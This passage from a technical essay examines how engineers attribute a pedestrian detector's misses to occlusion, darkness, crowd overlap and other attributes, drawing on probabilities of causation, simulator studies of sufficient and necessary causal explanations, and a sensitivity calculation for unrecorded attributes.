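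Crowds can cause misses in a way that vans cannot. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes per person, and a clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than a set limit. Feifel and colleagues set the limit at 0.5. Suppose two people each have a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the one behind stands 12 pixels to the side, with 70% of their box covered. The boxes have an overlap of 28/52, or 0.54, so the clean-up deletes the lower-scoring one, and the detector misses a person its network had found. If a van hides the same 70% of that person, there is no competing box, and a miss must have another cause. Training on more occluded people may help the detector find people behind vans but would do little to stop the clean-up step from deleting correct boxes.

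Feifel and colleagues published miss rates only for people without occlusion, so their study does not show whether occlusion by scenery or by crowds raises the miss rate more. Their counts would support a rough comparison. If the miss rates were around 40%, the margin of error for the difference between scenery and crowds would be about 7 points. The engineer would also have to hold fixed the share of each person that is visible, and using four equal bands of visible share would double the margin within each band to about 14 points.

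Automatic labels make the categories even less distinct. Onyenweaku and colleagues' occlusion score worked well for heavy occlusion but had an AUC of only 0.775 for partial occlusion. An engineer who labeled her data with it would put many partly occluded people in the wrong group.

### An average effect and a single miss

Even with clean labels, the miss rates for a whole test set may not explain any particular miss. Suppose an engineer renders 1,000 pedestrians in all four combinations of light and occlusion and gets these miss rates:

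| | Fully visible | Half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0% | 10% |
| Night | 10% | 20% |

The effects of darkness and occlusion add up, but this doesn't show that each attribute causes half of the misses in the last cell. Each would cause half if the detector missed 100 people whenever it was dark and another 100 whenever they were half hidden. The table would look the same if 100 people behaved like the woman behind the van, 100 behaved like the man, and the detector always found the rest, but then every miss in the last cell would involve both attributes. You can tell the two test sets apart from the four results for each person, but not from the miss rates.

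*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) derives limits on what such rates reveal about single cases. Take a person the detector missed at night. If nothing confounds the comparison, the probability that it would have found the same person by day is at least

(miss rate at night − miss rate by day) / miss rate at night,

and at most the smaller of the night miss rate and the day detection rate, divided by the night miss rate. In the invented test set, this probability lies between 29% and 100% for a tall figure and between 5% and 100% for a short one. An engineer who says that darkness caused a particular miss could be right almost always or almost never.

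Rendering the same scene both by day and in the dark resolves the question. In the earlier example of 500 simulated pairs, the detector missed 55 people by day and 100 in the dark. From these totals alone, the probability that a person missed in the dark would have been found by day could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. Comparing the pairs shows that the detector found 60 of those 100 people by day, so the probability is 60%, and it also identifies which 60 they were.

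### Sufficient and necessary explanations

Four renders cover two attributes, but a street scene may contain twenty objects that matter, which gives more than a million combinations. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) adapted the kind of causal theory Halpern works on to explain single failures of automated vehicles. They looked for a sufficient explanation, which is a set of objects that still reproduces the failure when everything else is removed, while no smaller part of the set does.

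*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, October 2026) adds the necessary explanation, a smallest set of objects whose removal changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a neural network steers a car along a track and hits an obstacle. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does.

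Darkness and occlusion together are the only sufficient explanation for the detector missing the woman, and each alone is a necessary one. For the man, each alone is sufficient, and only the pair is necessary. Yaacov and colleagues also rank objects by degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the object. Darkness and occlusion each have a responsibility of 1 for the woman's miss and ½ for the man's. Unlike Shapley values, responsibilities don't have to add up to 1.

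Finding the smallest set takes too many simulations when there are many objects, so the method uses a shortcut:

1. Rerun the failed scene 50 times, each time changing a random selection of obstacles, and keep the selections that change the outcome.
2. Discard every selection that contains a smaller successful one.
3. Estimate each obstacle's responsibility from the selections that remain, and rank the obstacles.
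4. Remove obstacles from the original scene in that order until the outcome changes.
5. Test subsets of the removed obstacles, to drop any that made no difference.

Yaacov and colleagues tried this on 15 track layouts in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 100 failures per layout and 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. They did not let the method remove the obstacle that the car hit, because that answer would be trivial. The method needed fewer simulations than exhaustive search in every setting, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, it needed 66 runs instead of 300, while on a curved MetaDrive road with 19 obstacles, it needed 324 instead of 340. The hardest setting still took 2,305 runs.

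They also looked for a similar scene in which the car doesn't crash by moving only the obstacles in the necessary explanation. On straight MetaDrive roads with a budget of 100 runs, this worked in 70% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for random changes and 15% to 35% for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past simulations. In LiteRacer, random changes also succeeded every time with 400 runs, but they usually altered the scene more than needed.

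The method works by removing objects, so it needs some adaptation for missed pedestrians, because attributes such as lighting and pedestrian size cannot be removed. Elimelech and colleagues similarly distinguish elements, such as obstacles, from parameters, such as the curve of the track, which every scene must have. For each attribute that cannot be removed, the engineer has to choose a reference value, such as daylight, full visibility or a distance of 15 m. Seven attributes with two values each give only 128 combinations, so she can render them all and skip the shortcut. The explanation depends on the reference values, so choosing dusk instead of daylight might change it.

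The method also assumes that each attribute can change without affecting the others, so the list should include only attributes the engineer can set separately, such as distance, body height, lighting and the van's position.

Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, change an attribute's value instead of removing the attribute, and give more weight to causes where a small change is enough to avoid the failure. This suits pedestrians better, since a van that partly hides someone can stand half a metre further back. But the engineer has to decide how to compare changes in different attributes. For example, the detector might find a person after either a 10-percentage-point increase in visible share or a rise from 1 to 20 lux, and which change is smaller depends on how the engineer scales the two.

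### How strong an unrecorded attribute would have to be

With the 400 matched pairs, the engineer could calculate how strong an unrecorded attribute would have to be to explain the gap by itself. A similar calculation works for any two miss rates, even if the data isn't paired.

Suppose occlusion does no harm, but a cluttered background multiplies the miss rate by k. If a share p₁ of the occluded people and a share p₀ of the visible people have cluttered backgrounds, the occluded people will appear to have a higher miss rate by a factor of

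R = (1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1)).

Solving for k gives

k = 1 + (R − 1) / (p₁ − R × p₀).

If p₁ is at most R times p₀, no value of k is large enough. The table applies the formula to four gaps from earlier sections, with a moderate and an extreme imbalance in the hidden attribute.

| Gap | R | k if 60% against 20% have it | k if 90% against 10% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short figures, night and day (invented) | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
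| Tall figures, night and day (invented) | 1.40 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Children and adults, Li and colleagues | 1.84 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Heavily occluded and visible people, Onyenweaku and colleagues | 4.5 | impossible | 8.8 |

The last row uses miss rates of 27% for the heavily occluded people and 6% for the visible ones, the highest rate that differences in distance could explain. To explain the remaining gap, a hidden attribute would have to be nine times as common among the occluded people and raise the miss rate almost ninefold. That is slightly more than the effect of being short by day in the invented test set, where the miss rate rose from 5% to 40%. An attribute that strong would probably have been noticed. A much weaker hidden attribute, one that raised the miss rate by an eighth, could explain the gap for short figures at night.

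The calculation is too optimistic in two ways. It considers one hidden attribute, but several can combine. Two unrelated attributes that each triple the miss rate, both with the 90% against 10% imbalance, would produce a ratio of 5.4, more than enough to explain the last row. The calculation also treats the measured gap as exact. The adjusted day-and-night gap of 2 points had a confidence interval starting at 0.3 points. If the true gap were 0.3 points, a hidden attribute with the moderate imbalance would only need to raise the miss rate by 4% to explain it.

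The engineer can also replace the guesses with measurements. If she suspects clutter, she can label the backgrounds of 100 occluded and 100 visible people by hand and put the share of cluttered backgrounds in each group into the formula.

### Is a rough attribution good enough?

Engineers may reply to these objections that they don't need the exact cause, because an imperfect ranking of attributes is enough to decide what to test next. Yaacov and colleagues make a related argument for sufficient explanations, which let engineers keep the few objects that matter and vary the rest to collect more examples of a rare failure.

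The reply is convincing for choosing tests. With 20 two-valued attributes, there is one baseline setting, 20 settings with one change and 190 with two. Rendering 500 scenes in each of these 211 settings takes 105,500 images. If a ranking from recorded data narrows the list to five attributes, 16 settings and 8,000 images are enough. The ranking only has to keep the important attributes on the list, even if it is wrong about causes. It will usually keep attributes that cause misses jointly. If the detector responded to everyone in a recorded data set as it did to the woman behind the van, both night and occlusion would have high miss rates, and the engineer would render all four combinations of the two.

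A rough attribution is a poor basis for choosing a remedy. Better street lighting would prevent all misses of people like the woman and none of people like the man, but Shapley values of one half each suggest that it would prevent about half of the misses. An engineer who knows only that occluded people have a high miss rate may pay for images of people behind vans when the misses come from the clean-up step deleting people in crowds.

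Rough attributions can also reinforce themselves. If the engineer tests mostly occluded pedestrians because occlusion ranked first, most of the new misses she collects will involve occlusion, and it will look even more important in the next ranking. An attribute that ranked low the first time, such as an unusual posture, may never be tested enough to show its effect. She can avoid this by setting aside part of every test budget, perhaps a fifth, for scenes drawn at random.
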